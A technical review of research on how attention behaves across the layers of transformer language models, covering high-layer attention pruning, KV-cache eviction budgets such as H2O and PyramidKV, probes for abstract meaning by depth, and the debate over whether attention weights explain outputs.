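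The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention in every layer. But noise that erased all the information in the digits' vectors did no harm in the top 10% of layers, about three of the 32. They report chance-level accuracy "in all cases" when they skipped attention. If that includes runs in which they skipped only those last few layers, the model can't have failed for lack of information from the digits. It may have failed because skipping attention also removed the value vector that the current token passes to itself, which the noise left intact.

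### Pruning the attention of the top layers

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed attention from high layers to make models faster. They deleted the query and key matrices there, so a token in those layers can no longer read from any other. It receives only its own value vector v, already transformed by the output matrices:

x′ = x + αv

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. For each pruned layer, Liu and Liu chose the value that let the model predict ordinary text best.

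They compared the effects of pruning different sets of eight of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping α at 1. The unpruned model averaged 65.6% on six multiple-choice tests. Pruning the top eight layers lowered this to 60.4%, and pruning the bottom eight lowered it to 32.7%, which is no better than guessing. Pruning a third set, mostly from the middle of the model, lowered it to 39.8%. This comparison removes attention from the same number of layers each time, whereas adding noise from layer k onward always affects the top layers too.

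Choosing α well made a large difference. With the top eight layers pruned and α at 1, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. With the chosen values it answered 61.5% correctly, compared with 70.6% for the unpruned model. These layers could not read from other tokens in either pruned version, so most of the drop with α at 1 came from what replaced attention.

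Liu and Liu attribute this to changes in the length of the vectors. Attention sinks are a more specific explanation. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token normally adds little, but with an α of 1 it adds the current token's value at full strength. The chosen α was 0.8 in the topmost layer and between 0 and 0.2 in the other seven, so in most of these layers the best replacement for attention added almost nothing.

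The cost of pruning depended heavily on the task. These are percentage scores for Llama 3.1 8B with the chosen values of α:

| Task | Unpruned | Top eight layers pruned |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 70.6 | 61.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 62.9 | 34.5 |
| Lcc (code completion) | 68.7 | 14.5 |

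Removing attention from the top six layers of Gemma 2 9B produced an even sharper contrast. The model's MMLU score stayed at 70.6%, while its GSM8K score fell from 68.3% to 30.0%.

Liu and Liu attribute the gap mainly to answer length. A TriviaQA answer usually ends within 16 tokens, but a GSM8K solution can take 256, and each token can introduce an error. If a pruned model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 85% of 16-token answers without an error but only 8% of 256-token ones. Multiple-choice tests hide small errors because the model only has to rank a few options.

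Length can't be the whole explanation. Lcc asks for only one line of code, yet its score fell the most. Code often requires the exact name of a variable or function from much earlier in the file. A model that can't read earlier tokens in its top layers may predict the right kind of name but fail to copy the exact one. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the missing attention was narrowly focused on those earlier names.

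Liu and Liu argue that high-layer heads matter less because the tokens' vectors become so similar that attention turns into plain averaging. As evidence, they cite a score that compares each token's vector before and after a layer. That score measures how much a layer changes a token, not how similar the tokens are to one another. A layer can make small changes even when its attention is very selective.

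### Choosing layers by attention entropy

Researchers can also use attention entropy to select a layer without removing anything. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) builds on DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by comparing the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown between the two layers. Suppose the earlier layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1 and "Sydney" 0.5, and the final layer gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 4 and 1, so DoLa prefers "Canberra".

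DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Sakai and colleagues instead tried the layer with the highest attention entropy and the layer with the lowest, choosing anew for every token. The table gives their scores on MC3, a TruthfulQA measure for questions with several correct answers:

| Model | No contrast | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
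| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

Choosing layers with high or low attention entropy changes the score by about one point or less, except in LLaMA-7B, where low entropy did clearly better. Broad attention therefore does not seem to mark the layers with the most useful knowledge, since that should produce a consistent difference. Both choices beat ordinary decoding by a wide margin, so most of the gain seems to come from contrasting two layers, regardless of which entropy is chosen.

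The method also can't show whether a layer's attention is useful, because the layer's predictions depend on everything in the residual stream, including what earlier layers added. In LLaMA-7B, the candidate layers for TruthfulQA came from the second half of the model, and the layers with the lowest entropy were mostly between 22 and 30. This is weak evidence against steadily broadening attention, because the entropy includes the first token and was calculated after averaging the heads' weights.

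### Late attention and broad attention

In the models tested, attention in roughly the top quarter to third of the layers is largely redundant for short factual answers and multiple-choice questions, but not for arithmetic word problems, reasoning or code. When Zhang and colleagues removed image tokens from LLaVA 1.5, the effect similarly depended on the task.

None of these experiments shows that a model needs *broad* attention in its late layers, because noise, skipping and pruning affect diffuse and concentrated heads together. Neither kind was necessary for the answers that survive, and a few concentrated heads could account for the whole loss in the rest. Testing whether broad attention matters would require removing the diffuse and the concentrated heads of the same late layers separately.

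Knockouts of selected tokens have the opposite weakness and can miss diffuse attention. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, blocking ten of them removes 1% of the weight, which the softmax redistributes among the other 990. The head's output barely changes, even if the model depends on the average across all 1,000 tokens. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a more diffuse flow of information.

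Compensation by later layers mainly complicates tests of early and middle layers. Cutting attention in the top layers often has little effect too, but compensation is a poor explanation there because few or no layers come after them. More likely, the residual stream already contains the answer by then. A late head could still add to that answer in a normal run, even though removing it would not change the prediction.

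Unnatural inputs distort the comparison in the other direction. In a 32-layer model, random vectors at layer 5 pass through 27 more layers, each of which can amplify the error, while random vectors at layer 30 pass through only two. Early layers may therefore seem more important than they are. The difference that α made on TriviaQA shows that unnatural inputs also affect the results for late layers.

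Most of these interventions used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Liu and Liu also searched for α in the top eight of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers and found values between 0 and 0.2. This suggests that the model can predict ordinary text with little input from attention in those layers, but they are only a tenth of the total, and ordinary text is an easier test than GSM8K or code. Solutions of 256 tokens are also short compared with the output of current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. A small error per token would have far more chances to accumulate over that length, so how well models name a capital when late attention is cut is a poor guide to how much of it they need for long reasoning.

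## How many tokens each layer needs to keep

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache can become very large, so engineers look for entries to delete. Deleting entries also tests whether a layer depends on broad attention. If it does, the model's answers should get worse when most of that layer's entries are gone, whereas a layer that depends on a few tokens should lose little as long as the entries for those tokens remain.

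### Heavy hitters and recent tokens

Many later methods build on a rule from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*. It gives the cache a fixed budget and works as follows:

1. Add the key and value of each new token to the cache.
2. For every stored token, add up the attention it has received so far.
3. When the cache exceeds its budget, delete the token with the lowest sum, but always keep the most recent tokens.

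In the example, the budget is three tokens. After the fourth step, the third token has the lowest sum, so the model deletes it and no later token can attend to it. Keeping recent tokens protects those that have had little time to receive attention, although the sum still favours early tokens.

Zhang and colleagues expected a small cache to be enough because attention in OPT, a family of decoder models, looked very sparse. They counted a weight as zero if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its row, and by this rule more than 95% of the weights were zero in almost all layers. An attention sink alone can produce such a figure. If a head gives the first of 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.80 and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the others, each of those gets about 0.0002, which is below the cutoff of 0.008. The rule then counts 99.9% of the weights as zero, even though the head attends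 equally to all the other tokens.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the team masked the tokens with the highest sums, which they call heavy hitters. These probably included the sink, so the drop doesn't show how much the model needed the others.

### A smaller budget for each higher layer

H2O gives every layer the same budget. In *PyramidKV*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed giving lower layers more and higher layers less. They had plotted a Llama model's attention as it answered a question about several documents, averaged over the heads in each layer. In layer 0, attention was spread almost evenly over the whole text. In layers 6 to 18, it stayed mostly within each document, and in layers 24 to 30 it concentrated on a few tokens. Single examples from Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B looked similar.

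PyramidKV first keeps the last 8 tokens of the prompt in every layer. If B is the average number of further tokens per layer, the budgets are

top layer = B / β

bottom layer = 2B − B / β

with equal steps in between. Cai and colleagues set β to 20. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, B is 56, so the bottom layer keeps about 109 further tokens and the top layer about 3.

Each head then keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the last 8 tokens. Different heads can keep different tokens, so a top layer with 32 heads could hold up to 96 different tokens. A small budget therefore limits each head much more than it limits the layer as a whole.

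The team tested the method on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks that includes question answering, summarization and code completion. The most direct comparison is with SnapKV, which chooses tokens in much the same way but gives every layer an equal budget. These are average scores over 16 datasets:

| Model | Average tokens per layer | SnapKV | H2O | PyramidKV | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
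| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64 | 33.1 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 128 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,048 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 42.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 128 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |

With an average budget of 2,048 tokens, the top layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct keeps only about 110 tokens per head, yet the model scores as well as it does with the full cache. This is good evidence that the top layers don't need broad attention while the model writes its answers for these tasks.

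The evidence for the pyramid shape itself is weaker, because most of PyramidKV's lead at small budgets comes from one dataset, TREC, in which the model classifies questions after seeing examples. With 64 tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.0 on TREC with PyramidKV and 38.5 with SnapKV. On the other 15 datasets, PyramidKV averaged about 0.5 points higher than SnapKV and about 0.4 points lower than H2O.

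Even the TREC gain may not come from the pyramid. At a budget of 128, PyramidKV's score fell from 66.5 to 44.5 when it reserved the last 48 tokens of the prompt instead of the last 8. SnapKV scored 45.0 at the same budget. Reserving more tokens than PyramidKV, if SnapKV did so, could explain much of the gap between the two methods.

PyramidKV had a clearer advantage in the needle-in-a-haystack test. With a budget of 64 tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the needle 92.9% of the time using PyramidKV and 62.0% using SnapKV. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, searching texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the rates were 80.5% and 43.9%. Yet PyramidKV preserved only 1.87% more of the original attention than SnapKV at this budget, so the total attention weight preserved is a poor guide to whether the model can still find the relevant information.

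All these results have the same limitation. PyramidKV deletes entries only after the model has processed the whole prompt. Until then, every layer can attend to the full text, including when the model predicts the first token of its answer. A late layer could have used broad attention while the model processed the prompt and no longer needed it afterwards.

### Deleting entries while the model reads

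In *PyramidInfer*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2024) removed this limitation by also deleting entries while the model reads the prompt. To decide where to delete, they reduced the cache only in selected layers of the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, keeping the entries with the highest attention weights, and measured how well the model predicted text. Deleting entries in early layers made the predictions worse, but after layer 27, deleting 80% of the entries made little difference.

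This is more direct evidence than an attention map, but with a fifth of the entries, the layer could still attend to 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. Early deletions may also look more harmful than they are, as in the noise experiments.

The team also compared three ways of distributing the same 60% total reduction across the layers. The full cache scored 28.6% on GSM8K. Cutting the early layers least gave 29.6%, cutting all layers equally gave 28.3%, and cutting the early layers most gave 26.8%. The order was the same on MMLU, but the differences were small.

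Yang and colleagues tested whether different tokens need the same entries. For each token in the last 30% of a text, they selected the "top 80%" of the earlier text by attention weight. On average, this selection contained 86% of what was selected for the last token. Averaging the attention of neighbouring tokens before selecting raised the overlap to about 93%.

If the top 80% means 80% of the tokens, two random selections would already overlap by 80% on average, so these overlaps are less impressive than they look. The overlap was also lower in deeper layers. Yang and colleagues explain that a few tokens in those layers always receive high weights, while the rest have similarly low weights, so their order is unstable.

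### Counting the tokens that hold most of the attention

Zhao and Mastorakis (2025), in *SemShareKV*, measured how concentrated attention was without deleting any tokens. In each layer, they averaged the attention matrices over all heads and then over all query positions, which gave each token a single score. They sorted the tokens by score and counted how many they needed to reach a set share of the total. The count fell with depth in Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and MPT-7B, with small fluctuations.

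The agreement across three models counts against the claim that later layers attend more broadly, but a sink can make the count fall without any change in how a layer treats ordinary tokens. Suppose the share is 55%, the text has 1,000 tokens, and all tokens except the first have equal scores:

| Share of attention on the first token | Tokens needed to reach 55% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (perfectly even) | 550 |
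| 30% | 358 |
| 60% | 1 |

Zhao and Mastorakis don't mention removing the first token, so the measure can't separate a stronger sink from more selective attention to the rest.

Averaging over queries can hide differences between them. If each of 1,000 queries put all its weight on a different token, the average weight would be equal across those tokens and the count would be 550, although each query attended to only one token. If they all put their weight on the same token, the count would be 1. A falling count could therefore mean that queries in deep layers attend to more of the same tokens, rather than that each query attends more narrowly. Counting tokens for each query and then averaging the counts would distinguish the two.

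Zhao and Mastorakis also compared ways of distributing the cache across layers, but they describe the result inconsistently. By their definition, the best-performing pattern keeps more entries in deeper layers, but they conclude that deeper layers contain more redundant information and should keep fewer. They may have swapped two labels, but as written, the test doesn't show whether deeper layers should keep more or fewer entries.

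### How much the sinks explain

Cai and colleagues identify the few tokens that receive most of the attention in the upper layers as attention sinks. They also found such tokens at regular intervals throughout the text, which fits the finding that periods and line breaks can be sinks in Llama 2 7B. Sinks could therefore account for much of the concentration of attention in their plots.

They can't explain all the results from deleting entries. The head that gives 0.80 to the first token spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. If the cache keeps only the first token and ten others, the softmax raises the first token's weight to 0.998, and the head loses almost everything it gathered from the rest of the text. If the model relied on that broadly gathered information, losing it should make its answers worse. The good scores with about 110 tokens per head in the top layer suggest that the model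 usually doesn't rely on it.

A model also needs more than the sinks and the recent text. StreamingLLM, another method in the same comparison, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones in every layer. With 2,048 tokens per layer, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 32.4 on LongBench with StreamingLLM and 41.6 with SnapKV. Some layers evidently need to read particular tokens from the middle of the text, though this comparison doesn't show which layers.

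Late layers might also tolerate deletion because their attention has little left to contribute. For short answers, models can often do without attention in their top layers altogether. If that is the reason, a layer's tolerance of a small cache is weak evidence of whether its attention is narrow or broad.

### Budgets found by search

*MOSAIC* (Kodavanti and Arveti, 2026) used a search algorithm to choose each layer's budget. The algorithm tried different combinations of budgets, measured the model's scores and used the results to propose new combinations. It ran separately for each type of task and for four methods of choosing tokens, including H2O and SnapKV. With the same average budget, the resulting allocations beat giving every layer the same budget in 146 of 154 comparisons on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

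For SnapKV and H2O on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five middle layers (10, 14 to 16 and 20) received more than an equal share in 65% to 85% of the allocations, compared with 32% for the typical early layer and 31% for the typical late layer. The allocations don't form a pyramid that narrows from the first layer to the last. The search could have kept that shape if it had worked best, because one stage started from several simple shapes, including a steady decline across the layers.

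These middle layers overlap with the part of Llama 3 8B where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found attention sinks in nearly all heads. Some layers can apparently give much of their attention weight to the first token and still need many stored tokens, so concentrated attention is not a reliable sign that a small cache is enough.

The benefit depended strongly on the task. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, H2O's score with 2,048 tokens per layer rose from 62.8% to 96.1%. The largest gains came from hard needle tests. Scores for finding the most common words, which requires information from the whole text, rose by only 0.8 points on average. Budgets that worked best for code did worse than equal budgets on questions about a single document, and the reverse was also true.

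Kodavanti and Arveti used the same examples to select the budgets and to score them. Gains of a point or less, which are common on LongBench, could therefore partly come from the selection. The gains on RULER are often too large for the selection to be a likely explanation.

### Budgets for heads and prompts

Heads in the same layer can need very different budgets. Ada-KV, as *ECOKV* (2026) describes it, pools the attention weights of all heads in a layer, selects the largest ones and gives each head one entry for each of its selected weights. Suppose one head has weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With a shared budget of four entries, the first head gets one and the second gets three.

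In Kodavanti and Arveti's tests with equal budgets for every layer, Ada-KV beat SnapKV on only some tasks. With 128 tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 57.3 on code with Ada-KV and 54.8 with SnapKV, but on RULER it scored 50.9 with Ada-KV and 51.6 with SnapKV. Choosing each layer's budget by search improved Ada-KV further, so differences between heads and between layers both matter.

*ARC-KV* (2026) reports a larger effect from varying the budget across both layers and heads. Replacing these budgets with equal ones of the same total size lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, by 1.7 to 16.2 percentage points, with the greatest loss when the cache kept only 2% of its entries. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also finds that the estimated effect of deleting tokens varies substantially across layers and heads.

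*Predicting Future Utility* (2026) offers the most direct criticism of the fixed pyramid. It measured the loss from deleted entries in each layer. Under PyramidKV, this loss rose sharply in the deeper layers, which suggests that the pyramid keeps too few entries there. Ada-KV's losses followed those from giving every layer the same budget, because it only shifts budget between heads in the same layer. A method that set budgets across the whole model made the losses nearly equal across layers.

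Other methods adjust the budgets to each text. *Exploring a Layer-Wise Design Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes CAKE, which sets each layer's budget according to how its attention is spread over the text and how that attention changes over time. *Crystal-KV* (2026) readjusts budgets while a model writes out its reasoning. The paper reports that with equal budgets, some layers and heads had to delete entries that mattered for the final answer, while others held few such entries.

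Adapting budgets to the attention pattern doesn't always help, however. Cai and colleagues tried giving larger budgets to layers with higher attention entropy, which means more diffuse attention. With 64 tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 32.7 on LongBench, compared with 34.8 for the fixed pyramid and 33.1 for SnapKV's equal budgets. Giving more to layers with a higher Gini coefficient, which means more concentrated attention, resulted in a score of 32.6. At least in this test, how widely a layer spread its attention was a poor guide to how many tokens it needed.

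## Whether deeper layers hold higher-level meaning

Experiments on newer decoders mostly find abstract content near the middle of the model, not at the end. This conflicts with a common description of language models, in which early layers process grammar, middle layers process the meaning of words, and late layers integrate the text as a whole. If that description were right, broad attention in late layers would make sense, because the meaning of a passage depends on many tokens. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) points out that most layer-by-layer evidence for this hierarchy comes from older models, often BERT.

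Researchers can test for several specific kinds of high-level meaning:

- relations between items, such as whether a church and an organ are related
- the meaning of a sentence or passage, such as whether a review is positive
- abstraction away from wording, where a sentence and its translation have similar vectors

### How a probe works

To find out where a model represents whether an object is edible, researchers can run it on texts such as "An apple" and "A hammer", record the vector at the object in every layer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, for each layer. They then test each probe on objects it wasn't trained on. High accuracy means a simple rule, usually a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can extract the property from that layer.

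A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property being tested. Bogdan guarded against this when testing a probe for whether an animal would eat a food, by training it on herbivores and testing it on carnivores, or the reverse. A probe that had only learned to recognize plants would have got nearly every test item wrong.

Even a probe that detects the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, since a layer may contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't extract.

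### Items, relations and analogies

Bogdan first probed Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, using texts of a few words:

- For single items, the probes predicted 20 features, such as "is edible", for 300 objects. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7.
- For relations between two items, they predicted how likely people thought an object was to be found in a scene, whether two words were related, and whether an animal would eat a food. Accuracy peaked in layers 8 to 12.
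- For analogies between four items, they distinguished valid from invalid versions of 50 analogies. Accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 15.

One valid analogy was "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". The harder invalid version swapped only the last two items, giving "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Bogdan also included valid versions with both pairs reversed, so the order of either pair alone didn't show whether the analogy was valid. A probe could do better than chance only if the vector contained information about how the two pairs compared.

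The order of the peaks fits a hierarchy of abstraction, although the gap between relations and analogies is small. It could also have a simpler explanation. Information from four words has to reach the last one before the model can represent the analogy there, and that may take more layers than combining two words. The experiments don't separate this effect from the level of abstraction.

Even for analogies, probe accuracy peaked around the middle of the model. After that, accuracy on items and relations generally fell, though accuracy on item features rose again in the final layers. Bogdan suggests that the model returns to more concrete information in those layers to predict the next word.

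### Earlier text in deep layers

To see what the deeper layers contain, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each short text and probed the vector at the last word, "explore". The filler was essentially the same every time, so the probe could succeed only if information about the short text had reached that position. Accuracy was well above chance, and its peaks moved to deeper layers. Putting the filler before the short text had almost no effect, so the effect came from the distance between the text and the probed word.

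This supports part of the usual description, because deep layers do hold information from farther back. But the relationship between "church" and "organ" is no more abstract after 100 words of filler than before. Bogdan concludes that deep layers may compress earlier text without making it more abstract.

The result doesn't show diffuse attention either. A single head could copy the relation from "organ" to "explore" by putting all its attention weight on one token, or several heads could pass it along through the filler.

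### Two peaks in larger models

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, accuracy on relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and in layers 25 to 33. Not all large models show this pattern. It also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, which has 80 layers too, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters.

Between the peaks, accuracy dipped on the short texts but rose on the texts followed by filler, where it was highest around layer 35. Bogdan offers two explanations and calls both speculative. The model might have one hierarchy for the meaning of a phrase or sentence, which feeds a second one for the wider context. Or it might use the wider context to update the meanings it formed at the first peak. All these peaks come before the midpoint of the model.

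From layer 40 to layer 70, the information that attention added seemed to alternate between neighbouring layers. When accuracy rose at one layer, it tended to fall at the next, with an average correlation of −0.33 between successive changes. This alone is weak evidence, because random measurement error would produce a correlation of about −0.5. If the measured accuracy is too high at one layer, the change before it looks too large and the change after it too small.

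The agreement between experiments is better evidence. The layer-to-layer changes had an average correlation across experiments of 0.31 in the 70B model and 0.06 in the 3B model. Some experiments shared items, so they weren't fully independent, but the late layers of the larger model may well differ from their neighbours in what their attention contributes.

### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers so that, for example, layer 4 ran before layer 3. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but changing the first layer was catastrophic, and changing the last could also do serious damage. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the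 Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected predictions.

These results count against a strict ladder in which each middle layer needs the finished output of the one before. They are compatible with a looser order, and Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. In detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
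2. In feature engineering, the layers up to about the midpoint build features that depend on context, such as which sense of a word is meant.
3. In prediction ensembling, later layers convert these features into candidates for the next token.
4. In residual sharpening, the final layers suppress unlikely candidates.

The boundaries are approximate, and one layer can take part in several stages. Deleting or swapping whole layers can't show what each stage does, so the evidence for this comes from other measurements.

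For the second stage, the team trained probes to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Across five model families, the probes' accuracy peaked around the middle of the model. The team also applied the logit lens, which multiplies an earlier layer's vector by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into vocabulary scores. Around the middle of the model, the resulting predictions were still very uncertain.

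Lad and colleagues infer that the model has computed the word's meaning by then but hasn't yet used it for prediction. If so, the probe succeeds before the information affects the output. However, the logit lens may understate what the middle layers contribute, because their vectors may not yet be in the form that the final matrix is trained to decode.

The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the model's midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through, while neurons that lower scores become more common near the end. Feed-forward blocks can't read from other positions, so this part of the account is about turning information into a prediction, not gathering more of it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion from experiments with corrupted tokens.

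One of the team's measurements does seem to support broader attention in later layers. The share of attention on the preceding 1 to 16 tokens was high in early layers and fell with depth. But that attention didn't necessarily spread over many other tokens. Lad and colleagues don't mention excluding the first token, so a stronger attention sink there could explain much of the decline.

### Why middle layers often work best

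A layer's vectors can also be used to summarize a whole text, and researchers call these summaries embeddings. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the embeddings from every layer on 32 tasks, including sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

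*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found gains of at least 2% in three models. Gains that small could partly come from choosing the best of many layers on the same tasks used to measure the gain, but a 16% gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The middle layers also did best in Mamba models, which have no softmax attention, so good representations there don't require any particular pattern of attention weights.

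A likely reason for the decline near the end is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues' tests of image models give this some support. A model that predicts image patches in sequence did best in its middle layers, while four models trained in other ways improved all the way to the last layer. But BERT also had better intermediate layers, and it learns to fill in masked words, so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation.

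Comparing languages tests more directly whether a model abstracts away from wording. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes earlier work on multilingual models, which found that representations in different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the way through the layers, then less similar. This is the deepest peak described here and the best evidence that some abstraction continues into later layers.

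### Where meaning peaks and where attention is broad

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues come closest to measuring both. They recorded attention and trained probes at every layer on multiple-choice questions and a sentence classification task. They also repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger decoders. Performance peaked in layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where it was 10% to 20% better than in early or late layers.

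When they instead used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice questions from each layer, accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat through the first 40% to 60% of the layers and then rose sharply. The layer where a probe works best can therefore come well before the layer that gives the best answers. Better answers from late layers don't show that those layers contain more abstract information.

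The table converts layer numbers to a percentage of each model's depth:

| Measurement | Source | Depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Features of single items, 3B model | Bogdan | 7–25% |
| Relations between two items, 3B model | Bogdan | 29–43% |
| Four-item analogies, 3B model | Bogdan | 36–54% |
| Relations and analogies, 70B model | Bogdan | 15–20% and 31–41% |
| Word meaning in context | Lad and colleagues | Around the middle |
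| Embedding tasks | Skean and colleagues | Often around the middle |
| Probes and embedding tasks | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 25–75% |
| Similarity between languages | *Brain-Language Model Alignment* | About 75% |
| Broad attention | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | First 20% or less |

In this comparison, broad attention comes before the peak in abstract content. The best representations occur at depths where many heads put much of their weight on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the early layers mix in context from across the text and the middle layers then refine it. If so, broad attention helps prepare high-level meaning rather than resulting from it, though their experiments don't test this directly.

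Some attention profiles fit this pattern less well. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Adeseye and colleagues found high entropy in the first layer and again in layers 7 to 10 of 16, about where the probes for word meaning are most accurate. That overlap could point to a link between diffuse attention and meaning, but in the middle layers rather than the later ones. The late rise in entropy that Chen and colleagues found occurs in layers where most of the probes have become less accurate.

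These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models, texts and measures. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about research on layers in general, where studies compare different things, including probe accuracy, similarity scores, blocks of layers and geometric properties.

The link between diffuse attention and understanding is an inference, because no study in this section reports both how widely attention spreads and the depth at which abstract content appears for the same model on the same texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured attention on mathematics problems, code and web pages, but ran their probes on other datasets. Lad and colleagues measured attention on general text, but measured word meaning on pairs of sentences.

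Measuring probe accuracy and how diffuse attention is on the same texts would make the comparison fairer, but many things change with depth, so the two could peak together without being connected. A stronger test would check whether, within a single layer, probes are more accurate on texts where attention to the ordinary tokens is more diffuse.

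## Attributing an output to parts of the input

By the late layers, the vector at a position holds information from many tokens, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there. An attribution method has to score the parts of the input themselves, such as tokens, sentences or passages, for their influence on the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts a part as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. By that definition, an attention weight is at best a prediction of the effect of removing a part.

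### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) doubted that attention weights were even good predictions of an input's importance. They studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with an attention layer on top. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary, Jain and Wallace found that the weights didn't correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one could often change the weights without much effect on the output. If two very different sets of weights produce the same output, neither can be its only explanation.

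Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time, but a real model uses the same parameters to produce the weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also compared learned weights with uniform ones, measured how much the weights varied between training runs, and tested learned and alternative weights in a simpler model. The alternative weights did worse in the simpler model, so the learned ones contained useful information about the task. Part of the disagreement was over the word "explanation", since weights can be one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

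Both objections still apply to decoders. If a name occurs twice and the two positions have similar value vectors, a head can move weight from one to the other with little effect on its output. But knockout experiments show that blocking attention to certain tokens changes a decoder's answers, so the weights contain evidence about where information travels. Recurrent networks already had the gap between positions and words, because their state at each position mixes the current word with earlier ones.

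### Plausible maps from scrambled input

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, wanted to use attention heads to study how models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on the method after testing its assumptions. By the middle layers, a token's vector had become much less similar to its original embedding. The attention maps also still looked linguistically structured after the team shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions.

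The scrambling result is a good reason not to judge a heatmap by eye, but it doesn't show that the original maps were wrong. A head that always attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern on scrambled text, and that pattern would still correctly show where the head attends.

A vector's loss of similarity to its starting point is weaker evidence that it no longer represents its token, because feed-forward blocks also move the vector away from that point when they add information about the token itself. For example, the vector for "Iron Man" comes to contain "Marvel". Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either attention test, and the only model they show is BERT, an encoder, so their critique doesn't establish how often heatmaps mislead in decoders.

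A similar problem arose when predicting the properties of words from BERT's embeddings. On one dataset the predictions scored 0.25, and replacing the words' true categories with random ones lowered this only to 0.23. Shuffling all the properties lowered it to 0.10, but the highest score the method could reach on the shuffled data was only 0.13. So a score can be close to the highest possible even when the properties are meaningless. But the drop from 0.25 to 0.10 suggests that the embeddings contained some information about the words' real properties.

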